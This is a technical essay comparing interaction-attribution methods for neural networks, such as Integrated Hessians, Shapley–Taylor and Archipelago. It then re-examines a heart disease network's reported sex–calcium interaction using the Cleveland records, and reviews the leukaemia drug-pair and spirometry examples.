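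Janizek and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients could be applied three times to measure three-way interactions, but they don't pursue this. Butler and colleagues apply it this way in a simulated test, where the resulting values identified the two three-way products in the true function. However, leakage gets worse with each application. For $x_1x_2x_3$, three applications give 27 cells, only six of which involve all three features, so the three-way interaction gets 22% of the total, the pairs get 67%, and the individual features get 11%.

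### What a clean separation would look like

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a standard for judging leakage. They start with every feature at the baseline, move one to the patient's value, and call the change in output that feature's synergy. For a pair, they move both features together and subtract the two single-feature synergies from the change in output. The result is the pair's synergy, which equals the mixed difference with all other features at the baseline. For three or more features, they subtract the synergies of all the smaller groups within the set.

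Each synergy is a function of the patient's values. With a baseline of zeros, $f = 5 + 2x_1^2 + 4\sin x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2$ has these synergies:

- no features: 5
- $x_1$ alone: $2x_1^2$
- $x_2$ alone: $4\sin x_2$
- the pair: $3x_1x_2^2$

They prove that only this division meets four requirements. First, the values must satisfy completeness. Second, a group must get zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores. Third, adding a function in which a group has no interaction must not change that group's value. Fourth, under the baseline test for interactions, a group's interaction must be zero if the output stays constant whenever only that group's features move away from the baseline.

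The baseline test assumes that a feature at its baseline is absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable. Clinical features such as sex have no such baseline. For these features, a synergy is still a correct comparison between particular patients, but calling it a feature's pure effect overstates the result.

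A model with 13 features has 8,192 synergies, including the one for no features. A method that reports only single features and pairs must therefore assign the larger groups' synergies to those entries, and there is no single right way to do so. Dividing up a pair's synergy is harder to justify, because the pair already has its own entry. Integrated Hessians fails the baseline test, which, for methods that report pairs, requires all of a pair's synergy to go to that pair.

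### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians. It computes the synergies of single features and pairs directly from the model's predictions, subtracts them from the function, and applies Integrated Hessians to the remainder. In the toy model of calcium and sex, this gives the same values as the Shapley–Taylor index, including −0.8 for the pair. In the example with the wrong sign, it gives the pair −0.2.

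For a model with 13 features, the synergies require only 92 predictions per patient: one at the baseline, 13 with one feature changed and 78 with two. The remainder requires more work because its Hessians must exclude the parts already assigned. Some of the interaction effects in the remainder also still go to self terms. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the augmented version gives the same result as the original, with 1/9 going to each self term.

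Their second proposal, Sum of Powers, also stops this leakage. It sets each self term to the feature's own synergy and divides the synergies of larger groups among pairs only. Pairs with larger exponents get more. For $x_1x_2x_3$, each pair gets a third. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$, the two pairs that include $x_1$ get ⅜ each and the other pair gets ¼.

One argument for Integrated Hessians was that its rows add up to the Integrated Gradients attributions. Baniecki and colleagues prove that Sum of Powers can be divided up to do the same, so this property is no reason to accept leakage. Integrated Hessians still needs less computation when there are many features, because Sum of Powers has to compute Integrated Gradients repeatedly with different subsets of the features held at their baselines. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also present Sum of Powers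 mathematically but don't test it on trained networks.

### Directional values

Baniecki and colleagues compare several methods on their earlier example, $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, where $x_2$ has an effect only when $x_1$ is present. The table shows their results at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where the output is 2. "Repeated Shapley" applies the Shapley value to its own output, as Integrated Hessians does with Integrated Gradients.

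| Method | Self term of $x_1$ | Self term of $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Shapley | 1¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Integrated Hessians | 1⅑ | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of Powers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Directional Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | ⅓ for $x_2$ on $x_1$, ⅔ for $x_1$ on $x_2$ |

Both methods that apply an attribution method to itself give $x_2$ a self term, although $x_2$ has no effect on its own. Baniecki and colleagues say this happens because such methods vary both features at once. The last row shows their own directional measure, described earlier for two features. With more than two features, the result may depend on which others are present, so they average over the possible sets of other features using Shapley value weights.

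In the toy model, each directional value is −0.4, and the two add up to the full −0.8. In general, the two values add up to the Sum of Powers value if the attributions come from Integrated Gradients, and to the Shapley–Taylor value if the attributions are Shapley values.

Baniecki and colleagues also give the example of a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that adds whole numbers. A minus sign contributes nothing without the number that follows it. Integrated Hessians correctly found an interaction between the minus sign and the number 5, but it also gave the minus sign a self term. The directional method built on Shapley values did not have this problem. Their other experiments use language and image models, so they don't show how well directional values work on clinical tables.

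### What Shapley-based methods do with the same product

Shapley-based methods need only the model's predictions with different sets of features present. The oldest of those considered here is the Shapley interaction index. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, explain it by treating two features as a single player in a game. The index is the Shapley value of this combined player, minus the Shapley values that each feature has when the other is absent. It also equals the average mixed difference over all combinations of the remaining features:

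$$I(i,j) = \sum_{S} \frac{(n-2-|S|)!\,|S|!}{(n-1)!}\Big[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ is any set of features that excludes $i$ and $j$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Zhang and colleagues interpret a positive value as cooperation towards a higher output and a negative value as an adversarial effect.

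The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the synergies of single features unchanged and divides those of larger groups equally among their pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the single-feature and pair values whose sums best reproduce the model's output over all combinations of present and absent features. When there are only two features, these values equal the synergies.

The next table compares the methods on two products, each with a value of 1 and a baseline of zeros. For the Shapley interaction index, the single-feature values are ordinary Shapley values.

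| Method | $x_1x_2$: each feature | $x_1x_2$: the pair | $x_1x_2x_3$: each feature | $x_1x_2x_3$: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | ¼ | ½ | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Augmented version | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | −⅙ | ½ |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | 1 | ⅓ | ½ |

With only two features, every method except Integrated Hessians gives the full interaction to the pair. With three, all of them must misrepresent something. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair its average mixed difference, which is easy to interpret, but its values add up to more than the output. Shapley–Taylor values add up correctly, but they make a three-way interaction look like three pairwise ones. Faith-Shap gives the best overall approximation, but it assigns a negative value to features that never lower the output.

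Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that methods like Shapley–Taylor may suit someone looking for strong pairwise interactions, while methods like Integrated Hessians may suit someone interested in single-feature effects as well as pairwise ones. Checking a known clinical interaction between two factors seems closer to the first purpose. The Shapley-based methods also use only the actual values of a yes/no feature, so their results don't depend on how the network treats values in between, such as a patient coded as 37% female. But they can still involve unrealistic combinations of features.

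### The dispute over Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu object to both Integrated Hessians and Shapley–Taylor. They accept that non-additivity, the extent to which effects fail to add up, is useful for detecting an interaction, but argue that it is a poor measure of how the interaction contributed to a prediction. Their example is the film review discussed earlier, where both methods give positive values to pairs of its four negative adjectives. They think most people would expect "bad" and "awful" to have a negative score together.

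Their alternative, Archipelago, has two parts. ArchDetect computes the squared mixed difference for each pair of features, once with all other features at the patient's values and once with them at the baseline, and averages the two. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if A interacts with B and B interacts with C, all three form one group. ArchAttribute scores each group by moving it alone from the baseline:

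$$\text{score of group } I = f(\text{only } I \text{ present}) - f(\text{baseline})$$

The pair scores 1 for $x_1x_2$, and the whole group scores 1 for $x_1x_2x_3$. Tsang and colleagues propose as an axiom that in $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the first two features should get $x_1x_2$ and the third should get $x_3$. Integrated Hessians violates this axiom because it assigns half of the product to the self terms.

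They also compared each method's scores for phrases in film reviews with people's ratings of the same phrases, using only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index.

Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute measures the total contribution of a set of features, not an interaction. They prove that its score is a group Shapley value. Their proof considers a group that does not interact with any feature outside it. Adding such a group changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present, so any average of these changes, including the Shapley average, must equal ArchAttribute's score. They therefore consider the comparison with Integrated Hessians faulty, though they say that both quantities can be useful. In their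 own tests they used ArchDetect instead.

The reply seems right about what ArchAttribute measures. In the toy model, its score for calcium and being a woman together is +0.7, the whole difference in the model's output between the patient and the baseline. Without the interaction, the score would be 1.5, but a reader can't tell from 0.7 alone whether the model contains an interaction. A clinician asking whether the model gives calcium less weight in women needs the mixed difference, which is −0.8.

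The ratings test doesn't settle how faithful Integrated Hessians are either. People rated each phrase's total sentiment, which doesn't measure non-additivity, so a perfectly faithful measure of interaction could do badly on the test. Tsang and colleagues describe their goal as consistency with people's prior beliefs, which means they were testing plausibility more than faithfulness.

Their warning about interpretation is still useful because a positive interaction between two negative words is easy to misread. Reporting the group's total effect next to its interaction value would prevent this mistake.

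Archipelago's groups also raise a practical problem. Almost every feature in a trained network may interact slightly with another, so merging overlapping pairs could put all the features into one group. Tsang and colleagues avoid this in their illustrations by using only the three or five strongest pairs. The remaining interactions then cross group boundaries, so the scores no longer have to add up exactly to the prediction.

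### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses both families of methods. Baniecki and colleagues compute Shapley values exactly when there are fewer than 20 features. For larger problems, they recommend the approximations in shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions. They also cite a 2026 application of Shapley interactions to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that predicts the time until an event such as death.

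Methods that integrate derivatives are still used for models that match images with text. Baniecki and colleagues compared one of these, exCLIP, with FIxLIP, which is based on a value related to the Shapley value. They combined four labelled photographs into a grid and measured the share of the interaction that each method assigned to a word and the correct photograph. Guessing would score 0.25. On CLIP, a widely used model, exCLIP scored 0.86 and FIxLIP scored 0.79 when all four objects were named. The best directional method scored 0.90 and took much less time.

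A prompt to a large language model can contain thousands of words, so newer methods such as ProxySPEX search for a few important interactions instead of computing every pair. Integrated Hessians now appears in this literature mostly as a point of comparison or a basis for new theory.

A clinical network with 13 features is small enough for researchers to compute exact Shapley–Taylor values, which don't count part of a pair's interaction as an effect of either feature alone. Integrated Hessians is more useful for models with hundreds of inputs, where it can quickly identify pairs worth examining. Researchers can then check the size and sign of each interaction by comparing the model's predictions directly.

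## What did the heart disease model learn about women and coronary calcium?

Janizek and colleagues tried their method on a network that predicts heart disease, where doctors already had expectations about what it should have learned. They found a negative interaction between female sex and the number of coronary arteries containing calcium, and took this as evidence of the well-known under-recognition of heart disease in women. The patient records are public, so we can check whether the pattern the network learned from has anything to do with under-recognition.

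### The patients and the network

The records come from the Cleveland Clinic. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988) lists 303 patients, each with 13 features and a diagnosis from angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries after an injection of dye. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page, a patient counts as having heart disease if a major vessel has lost more than half its diameter.

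The features include age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, type of chest pain and the results of an exercise test. The calcium feature is the number of major vessels (0 to 3) that appear to contain calcium on fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray.

Janizek and colleagues used 298 of the patients (202 men and 96 women), 137 of whom had heart disease. They trained on 238 patients and tested on the other 60. Their network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and trained for 200 passes through the data. They say they didn't tune these settings carefully because they wanted to interpret a reasonable model rather than build the best one.

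The network classified 52 of the 60 test patients correctly, an accuracy of 86.67%. It correctly identified 23 of the 28 patients with disease and 29 of the 32 without. Labeling every patient healthy would have been correct for 32 of them, so the network had clearly learned something. But because the test set was small, the network's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 76% to 93%.

The test score also gives almost no information about how well the network predicts for women with calcium. Only 15 women in the data have exactly one calcified vessel. A random split would put about three of them in the test set, and the network could get all three wrong and still score well.

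Janizek and colleagues explained the predictions using Expected Hessians, with the training patients as baselines and 200 samples per explanation. Their written description doesn't specify whether the output was a probability or log-odds, and the sign of an interaction can depend on which they used.

### The three interactions they reported

Besides sex and calcium, they plotted two other pairs of features. One was sex and the maximum heart rate that a patient reached during exercise. A higher heart rate lowered the predicted risk, and it did so more for men than for women. (The package's page on PyPI uses this plot as its example of an interaction.)

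The Cleveland records contain the same pattern. If we split the patients at 150 beats per minute, which is close to the average, the disease rates are:

| Maximum heart rate | Women with disease | Men with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Below 150 | 14 of 35 (40%) | 75 of 97 (77%) |
| 150 or above | 11 of 62 (18%) | 39 of 109 (36%) |

The rate is 22 percentage points lower in the higher group for women and 42 points lower for men. On the log-odds scale, the differences are 1.1 and 1.8. The network therefore seems to have learned a pattern that is in its data. But the gap of 0.7 between the sexes has a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.8, and with this few patients, this gap could easily be due to chance.

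The remaining pair was ST depression and calcium, where, as discussed earlier, the sign alone doesn't reveal the cause. Saturation is a plausible explanation, at least if the output was a probability. In the records, 48 of the 58 patients with two or three calcified vessels (83%) had heart disease, so an abnormal exercise test couldn't raise their risk by much.

### Calcium and disease in the Cleveland records

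Here are the disease rates by sex and number of calcified vessels, from the file that Aha documented. Four men have no vessel count and are left out. The 95% intervals show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Calcified vessels | Women with disease | 95% interval | Men with disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 65 (15%) | 9–26% | 36 of 111 (32%) | 24–42% |
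| 1 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–90% |
| 2 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 36–82% | 23 of 25 (92%) | 75–98% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 51–100% | 13 of 16 (81%) | 57–93% |

In the row for one vessel, the disease rate among men is 50 percentage points higher than among men with no calcified vessels, but the same difference among women is only 5 points. The mixed difference on the log-odds scale is −1.93, so the interaction is strongly negative on both scales.

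Its 95% interval runs from −3.59 to −0.28, which excludes zero. However, this is the most striking comparison in the table and we picked it after seeing the results, so the interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison also depends on only 15 women, three of whom had heart disease. Nine or ten of them would have had to have it for calcium to have the same effect on women's log-odds as on men's.

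The other rows are less clear. With two vessels instead of none, the mixed difference is −1.0, but the interval runs from −3.0 to 1.0. With three vessels, the sign reverses because all four women had disease and three of the 16 men didn't.

A logistic regression uses all the rows at once by assuming that each extra vessel raises the log-odds by the same amount. In a model with only sex, vessel count and their product, each vessel adds 1.17 to the log-odds for women and 1.36 for men. The coefficient on the product is −0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.93 to 0.55. It is negative, as Janizek and colleagues reported, but it is small and the interval includes positive values.

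If we ignore the number of vessels and compare patients with any calcium to patients with none, the mixed difference is −0.86, with an interval from −2.05 to 0.33. The estimate is close to the −0.8 in the toy model.

If a model had learned exactly this coefficient of −0.86 and all the patients served as baselines, the interaction value for a woman with calcium would be −0.86 × ¼ × 0.37, or about −0.08 log-odds. The 0.37 is the share of patients who are men without calcium, the only baselines that would contribute to her value. The coefficient's interval gives a range from −0.19 to +0.03 for this value. In the earlier toy example, 200 samples gave an error of only about 0.01 for a value of this size, so the small number of patients creates much more uncertainty than the approximation of the integral.

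### One calcified artery or several?

Janizek and colleagues describe the finding in two ways. In the text, they refer to a negative interaction between female sex and the number of calcified arteries. In the plot's caption, they mention only women with calcium in one artery.

If the network had learned a single product of sex and vessel count, women with three calcified vessels would have the most negative interaction values, because they are furthest from the average patient, who has 0.67. Their values would be more than eight times as large as those of women with one. The caption is about one vessel, which suggests that the network instead learned a nonlinear effect, in which calcium in a single artery counts for little in women. The table shows the same pattern, so the network may have followed its data closely. The finding therefore depends on the 15 women in the one-vessel row (about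 12 of them in the training set, if the split was random).

The conclusion in the caption is that these women are less likely than men to be diagnosed with coronary artery disease. That is true in the records, but it doesn't follow from a negative interaction. Among patients with no calcium, women are also less likely than men to have disease. A model with no interaction could subtract the same amount from every woman's log-odds and still give women with one calcified vessel lower predictions than men with one.

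### Why did patients without chest pain have more disease?

The network also predicted a higher risk for patients who reported no chest pain than for patients with angina, the chest pain typical of heart disease. Janizek and colleagues called this "strangely unintuitive" and suggested it might come from how certain features were encoded or from bias in the data.

The records show the same thing:

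| Type of chest pain | Patients with disease |
|---|---|
| Typical angina | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Atypical angina | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Non-anginal pain | 18 of 86 (21%) |
| Asymptomatic | 105 of 144 (73%) |

So the network had learned a very strong pattern in its training data. The pattern probably comes from how patients were selected. Angiography is invasive, so doctors don't normally do it on people who feel well. Chest pain can be reason enough for an angiogram, but someone without it needs another reason, such as a worrying exercise test, and that reason is itself evidence of disease.

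The exercise results fit this explanation. Of the 144 "asymptomatic" patients, 80 developed angina during the exercise test, compared with 4 of the 23 with typical angina. So "asymptomatic" can't mean that these patients never had chest pain, and describing them that way is a little misleading.

This explanation can't be confirmed from the data, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository page lists a field for the date of catheterization but not for the reason a doctor ordered it. Either way, the pattern would be dangerous outside the clinic. A model that treats the absence of chest pain as a sign of heart disease might work for patients already referred for an angiogram, but it would give alarming predictions for healthy people.

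Janizek and colleagues were right to suspect a problem with the encoding, although it didn't cause this result. Their paper gives the number of patients in each category, and several of the names don't match the repository's documentation:

| Feature | Name in the paper | Category with that count in the repository's data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Typical angina (49) | Atypical angina (50) |
| Chest pain | Atypical angina (84) | Non-anginal pain (86) |
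| Chest pain | Non-anginal pain (23) | Typical angina (23) |
| Slope of the ST segment | Upsloping (21) | Downsloping (21) |
| Slope of the ST segment | Downsloping (139) | Upsloping (142) |
| Resting electrocardiogram | Normal (146) | Thickened heart muscle (148) |
| Resting electrocardiogram | ST-T wave abnormality (148) | Normal (151) |
| Resting electrocardiogram | Thickened heart muscle (4) | ST-T wave abnormality (4) |

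The counts differ slightly because the paper's version of the data is missing five patients: the four men without a vessel count, and one woman who had heart disease but no visible calcium. Without those five, every count matches. A recoded copy of the data also circulates, and it numbers these categories differently from the original, which would explain how the names got mixed up.

Wrong feature names affect what people conclude from an explanation, even though they don't change the network's predictions. The paper's summary plot includes a feature called "experienced atypical angina". If the plot uses the same names as the list, that feature is really non-anginal pain, and a cardiologist who compared it with the literature on atypical angina would be checking the wrong symptom.

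The "asymptomatic" group is labelled correctly, apart from the ambiguity about exercise, so a labelling mistake doesn't explain the surprising result about chest pain. Labelling mistakes don't affect sex, heart rate or the vessel count either.

### Chest pain complicates the calcium result

Chest pain type also differs between the men and women who have calcium. About two-thirds of the men with at least one calcified vessel are in the high-risk "asymptomatic" group (62 of 91), compared with just under half of the women (15 of 32). The gap is wider among patients with exactly one calcified vessel (32 of 50 men and 2 of 15 women). Calcium's apparently smaller effect in women could therefore be partly due to this difference in chest pain type.

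Separating the two groups gives these disease rates:

| Patients | No calcified vessel | One or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Asymptomatic" women | 10 of 25 (40%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| "Asymptomatic" men | 22 of 41 (54%) | 60 of 62 (97%) |
| Women with any type of chest pain | 0 of 40 (0%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Men with any type of chest pain | 14 of 70 (20%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

Among "asymptomatic" patients, the disease rate is 40 percentage points higher with calcium for women (80% vs. 40%) and 43 points higher for men (97% vs. 54%), which is nearly the same. But on the log-odds scale the interaction is clearly negative, at −1.5, because the difference for men is much larger in log-odds than the difference for women.

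For patients with chest pain, the interaction between sex and calcium is negative in probability but positive in log-odds. Calcium is associated with a heart disease rate 18 points higher in women and 39 points higher in men, which makes the interaction in probability negative. No woman with chest pain and no calcium had heart disease, and any increase from zero is infinite in log-odds. The usual fix is to add half a patient to every count, which gives log-odds increases of 3.0 for women and 1.7 for men, and so an interaction of about +1.3.

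These numbers are too small to show that calcium works differently in the two groups, since three women account for the whole increase among women with chest pain. The data constrain the answer so little that a network using all 13 features could reasonably learn a negative, negligible or positive interaction between calcium and sex, depending on the patient and on the scale of its output.

Janizek and colleagues report results from a single split of the data. Retraining the network on many splits, with new random starting weights each time, would show how often the interaction is negative. The retraining would be quick with 298 patients.

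### Under-recognition or less disease?

The negative interaction may not be real, but Janizek and colleagues say it supports "the well-known phenomenon of under-recognition of heart disease in women". They explain that women are less likely than men with the same cardiac risk factors to have clinically manifest coronary artery disease.

Under-recognition means that doctors miss heart disease in women who have it, which would be a reason to look harder for it. The explanation is instead that women have less heart disease than men with the same risk factors, which would, on its face, be a reason to worry less about women.

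The clinical review that the paper cites is mainly about the first claim. It warns that people underestimate women's risk because they wrongly believe that women are protected, and that women receive less aggressive treatment as a result. It also gives some support to the second claim, since it says cardiovascular disease develops 7 to 10 years later in women than in men. A woman is therefore less likely to have it than a man of the same age.

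Other cardiologists treat these as separate claims. In *Emergence of Nonobstructive Coronary Artery Disease*, written for a committee of the American College of Cardiology, Pepine, Ferdinand and colleagues say that doctors often recognize heart disease late in women, and that women with symptoms are less likely to have obstructed arteries than men with similar symptoms.

Both claims could be true without an interaction between sex and calcium. If women had half the odds of disease that men have at every level of calcium, the second claim would be true and the log-odds interaction would be zero. Under-recognition could likewise be equally common among women with and without calcium. To predict a negative interaction, we need a reason why calcium should raise the log-odds of disease less in women than in men.

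### What under-recognition would do to these data

Every patient in the Cleveland data had an angiogram, and the label depends on how narrow the arteries looked. If a doctor dismissed a woman's chest pain, she probably wouldn't have had an angiogram, so she would be missing from the data rather than labeled healthy.

Missing patients can change the disease rate, but in either direction. Imagine 1,000 women with calcium, of whom 400 have a narrowed artery, and three ways that doctors might choose whom to send for an angiogram:

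| How doctors choose | With narrowing | Without narrowing | Disease rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| They send half of each group | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| They send mostly the obvious cases | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| They often pick the wrong women | 100 | 300 | 25% |

In every row, doctors miss at least half of the women with disease. In the first row, the recorded rate is still correct, at 40%. In the second row, calcium looks more dangerous in women than it is, which would push the interaction upwards. Only the third row would produce a negative interaction, and only if doctors chose better among men or among women without calcium.

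The third row is plausible. Maas, in *Women and ischaemic heart disease*, recalls learning during cardiology training in the 1980s that women with chest pain were "weird", with atypical symptoms that almost never fitted the routine tests. Aha prepared the public files in 1988, so doctors probably chose the Cleveland patients when similar views were common. But the data don't record why each patient had an angiogram, so we can't use them to distinguish between the three rows.

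A better argument for a link with under-recognition concerns the label. Pepine and colleagues link the lack of recognition to how heart disease in women differs from the traditional model, which came from data on men with obstructed arteries. Women tend to have more diffuse disease, with fewer localized blockages. A woman could have calcium, angina and a poor outlook, but these data would count her as healthy if no artery had lost half its diameter. A network trained on them would correctly learn that calcium is a weaker sign of "disease" in women, because the definition leaves out a form of disease that is common in women.

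On this reading, the interaction would be a reason to worry about the model. If a hospital used its predictions to decide who needed treatment, women with calcium and diffuse disease would get falsely reassuring scores. Janizek and colleagues treat the match with under-recognition as a sign that the interaction makes sense, but a model that has learned to under-recognize disease in women needs to be fixed.

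### Other explanations

The interaction could also reflect biology. Women's coronary arteries are narrower than men's, even after adjusting for body size, and have fewer calcifications. If calcium in women more often accompanies diffuse disease than a single tight blockage, it would predict a 50% narrowing less well in women, regardless of how doctors chose their patients. The counts for women with one calcified vessel fit this explanation, but the counts for women with three do not. Only four women had three calcified vessels, however.

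Age is another possible explanation. Because women develop heart disease later than men, a woman and a man with the same amount of calcium may be at different stages of the disease. The network had age as an input and could have accounted for this, but with 96 women it had few examples to learn from.

The fluoroscopy count is also crude because it records how many vessels contain calcium, not how much calcium each contains. If men with one calcified vessel typically had more calcium in it than women did, the network would receive the same count for different amounts of calcium. It would then learn a weaker effect of calcium in women, even if the same amount is equally harmful in both sexes.

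Chance also remains a serious explanation, given the intervals above. Computing more model explanations for the same 298 patients won't separate these possibilities. A larger group of patients would reduce the role of chance, and giving them all the same test regardless of symptoms would remove the effect of referral. Measuring the amount of calcium would test the explanation about crude counts.

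### A different outcome could change the sign

Even a well-established interaction would hold only for the outcome the model predicts. The Cleveland network predicts whether an artery has narrowed by more than half. Many people would be more interested in whether a patient will have a heart attack or die, and narrowing relates to those outcomes differently in men and women. Women whose angiograms show no obstruction can still have persistent symptoms and later heart problems. This is now a research field of its own, and *Women's heart disease research in the Netherlands* (Dal Canto, Onland-Moret and colleagues, 2025) reviews the Dutch part of it.

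Suppose, using invented numbers, that calcium raised the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 2% to 6% in women and from 4% to 10% in men. The interaction between calcium and female sex would then be slightly positive in log-odds, at about +0.16, but negative in probability, a difference in sign that also occurs with smoking and asbestos.

Both results could be correct even if the interaction for narrowed arteries is negative. A published study in which calcium is an especially bad sign for women therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake in the Cleveland network. The study may have counted deaths, compared ratios of risk, or followed people who had no symptoms when they were scanned. To test the network, a study would need to use the same outcome and scale, in patients who came to angiography in a similar way.

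## Which other medical models have been checked through their interactions?

Janizek and colleagues also applied their method to a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The outside evidence came from laboratory measurements on patients' cells, so it is much stronger than the evidence for the heart disease network. Comparisons of this quality seem rare. Most other studies match a few of a model's interactions with published findings.

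### Pairs of leukaemia drugs

The data concern acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Each of the 12,362 samples records how one patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs from a set of 46. The network had 1,235 inputs. Of these, 46 identified the drugs in the pair, 112 identified the molecules those drugs act on, and 1,077 summarized the activity of groups of related genes in the patient's cells.

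Drug pairs that included venetoclax generally had a stronger predicted response, but venetoclax's contribution varied from sample to sample, partly depending on the other drug. The interaction value between venetoclax and artemisinin, a drug better known as a malaria treatment, was negative. This suggests that the two drugs together do less than their separate effects would imply.

To check this, Janizek and colleagues used data that the network had never received, on how cells responded to each drug alone. They combined these data with the responses to the pair in a standard measure called the combination index:

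$$CI = \frac{\text{dose of A in the mixture}}{\text{dose of A alone}} + \frac{\text{dose of B in the mixture}}{\text{dose of B alone}}$$

Each dose is the amount needed to kill half of the cells, and the mixture contains equal amounts of the two drugs. Suppose drug A alone needs 10 units and drug B alone needs 40. The index then depends on how much of the mixture it takes:

| Dose of each drug in the mixture | Combination index | Meaning |
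|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/10 + 4/40 = 0.5 | Synergy (positive interaction) |
| 8 | 8/10 + 8/40 = 1 | No interaction |
| 12 | 12/10 + 12/40 = 1.5 | Anti-synergy (negative interaction) |

An index of 1 means no interaction because a drug combined with itself has an index of 1. If 10 units of A kill half the cells, then 5 units plus another 5 units do the same, and 5/10 + 5/10 = 1.

Janizek and colleagues calculated the index for every sample treated with venetoclax and artemisinin, and divided the samples into synergistic and anti-synergistic groups. The interaction values were higher in the synergistic group, with a p-value of 2.31 × 10⁻⁴. If the values were unrelated to synergy, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 4,300 tries.

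Comparing the network's interaction values with the combination index is a better test than citing a textbook pattern. A researcher who looks for support in the literature can choose which finding to cite and how loosely to interpret it. The combination index has a fixed definition, and it might not have matched the network's values. The index and the interaction values also describe the same patients' cells, so the populations match.

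The test is also demanding because all of these samples have the same two drugs, so only the patients' gene activity can make the interaction value differ between them. To pass, the network has to distinguish patients in whom the drugs work well together from patients in whom they don't, which takes more than learning that the pair usually works poorly.

### What the drug comparison leaves open

The combination index partly depends on the network's training data. The single-drug doses were new, but the network had learned to predict the dose of the mixture. For example, two patients' cells might need the same single-drug doses, 10 and 40, while the mixture takes 4 units of each drug for one patient and 12 for the other. Their indices would be 0.5 and 1.5, and the difference would come entirely from the mixture. A network could separate these patients just by predicting the response to the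 mixture, and its interaction values might follow that prediction. A useful control would test whether the predicted response alone separates the two groups equally well.

The test also shows only that the values are higher in one group than in the other. That could be true if all of them were negative or all positive, so the test doesn't confirm that the interaction is negative.

The sign is uncertain for another reason. The baseline was all zeros, which represents a sample with no drugs, but every sample in the data had exactly two. If every pair of drugs worked better than the sum of its separate effects by the same amount, the network could fit the data perfectly without any interactions, by adding that amount to all its predictions, including the one for no drugs. The training data can therefore show that venetoclax and artemisinin do worse together than other pairs containing one of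 them, but not how the pair compares with each drug alone.

The direction of the output also affects how to interpret attributions and interactions. Janizek and colleagues say they trained the network to predict the dose that kills half the cells, so a lower number means a stronger response. But they interpret positive attributions as stronger responses and positive interactions as synergy, so a higher value of the output they explained must mean a stronger response.

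The interaction is small compared with venetoclax's overall contribution, although they call it strong. The scale on their plot of the interaction values ends at −0.0025, while the scale for venetoclax's attributions reaches 0.15. Part of the interaction may be assigned to other inputs, because adding venetoclax to a pair also switches on the inputs for the molecules it acts on. Summing the interaction values over all the inputs that describe each drug would give a fairer total.

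Janizek and colleagues report this comparison for only one pair of drugs, venetoclax and artemisinin, out of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 drugs. If someone ran the same test on every pair and no real relationships existed, the chance of getting at least one p-value this small would be about one in five. Nothing suggests that they searched in this way, but results for every pair would show whether this one is typical. They also don't report how many samples the comparison used or how large the difference was.

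The researchers found that the interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes. They had no outside evidence for this pattern, so it is a hypothesis that needs laboratory testing.

### Coughs in a lung function test

In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that records the volume of air exhaled over time. One of the main results is FEV1, the volume exhaled in the first second. Technicians normally discard attempts interrupted by a cough. Torop and colleagues trained a network to predict FEV1 from these rejected attempts, using recordings from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. They explained two of the network's predictions with SmoothHess, their method for measuring interactions around a single input.

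They divided each recording into half-second intervals and measured how the first interval interacted with the others. In the first recording, the patient coughed within the first four seconds, and the curve went flat while the exhalation paused. The first interval interacted most strongly with these flat stretches, and its own attribution was fairly low. In the second recording, which had no detectable cough in the first four seconds, the first interval had a high attribution. Its interactions were weaker and were with later parts of the recording, near small fluctuations in the curve.

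Torop and colleagues compare this with the known fact that coughing strongly affects FEV1, and argue that flat stretches should therefore be an important signal for the network. That fact is a reason to expect coughs to matter, but not to expect an interaction. A network could subtract a fixed amount for each cough, and the flat stretches would then matter without interacting with the first half-second.

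An interaction is plausible because a cough makes the start of the recording a less reliable guide to the patient's lungs. But this would depend on when the cough occurred, since a cough after the first second can't change the volume exhaled during that second. We also can't predict the interaction's sign or size from clinical knowledge about coughing.

The comparison uses only two recordings, so it is only an illustration. For a proper test, researchers could mark the coughs in several hundred recordings, without looking at the explanations, and check whether the interactions are stronger during coughs than in other intervals.

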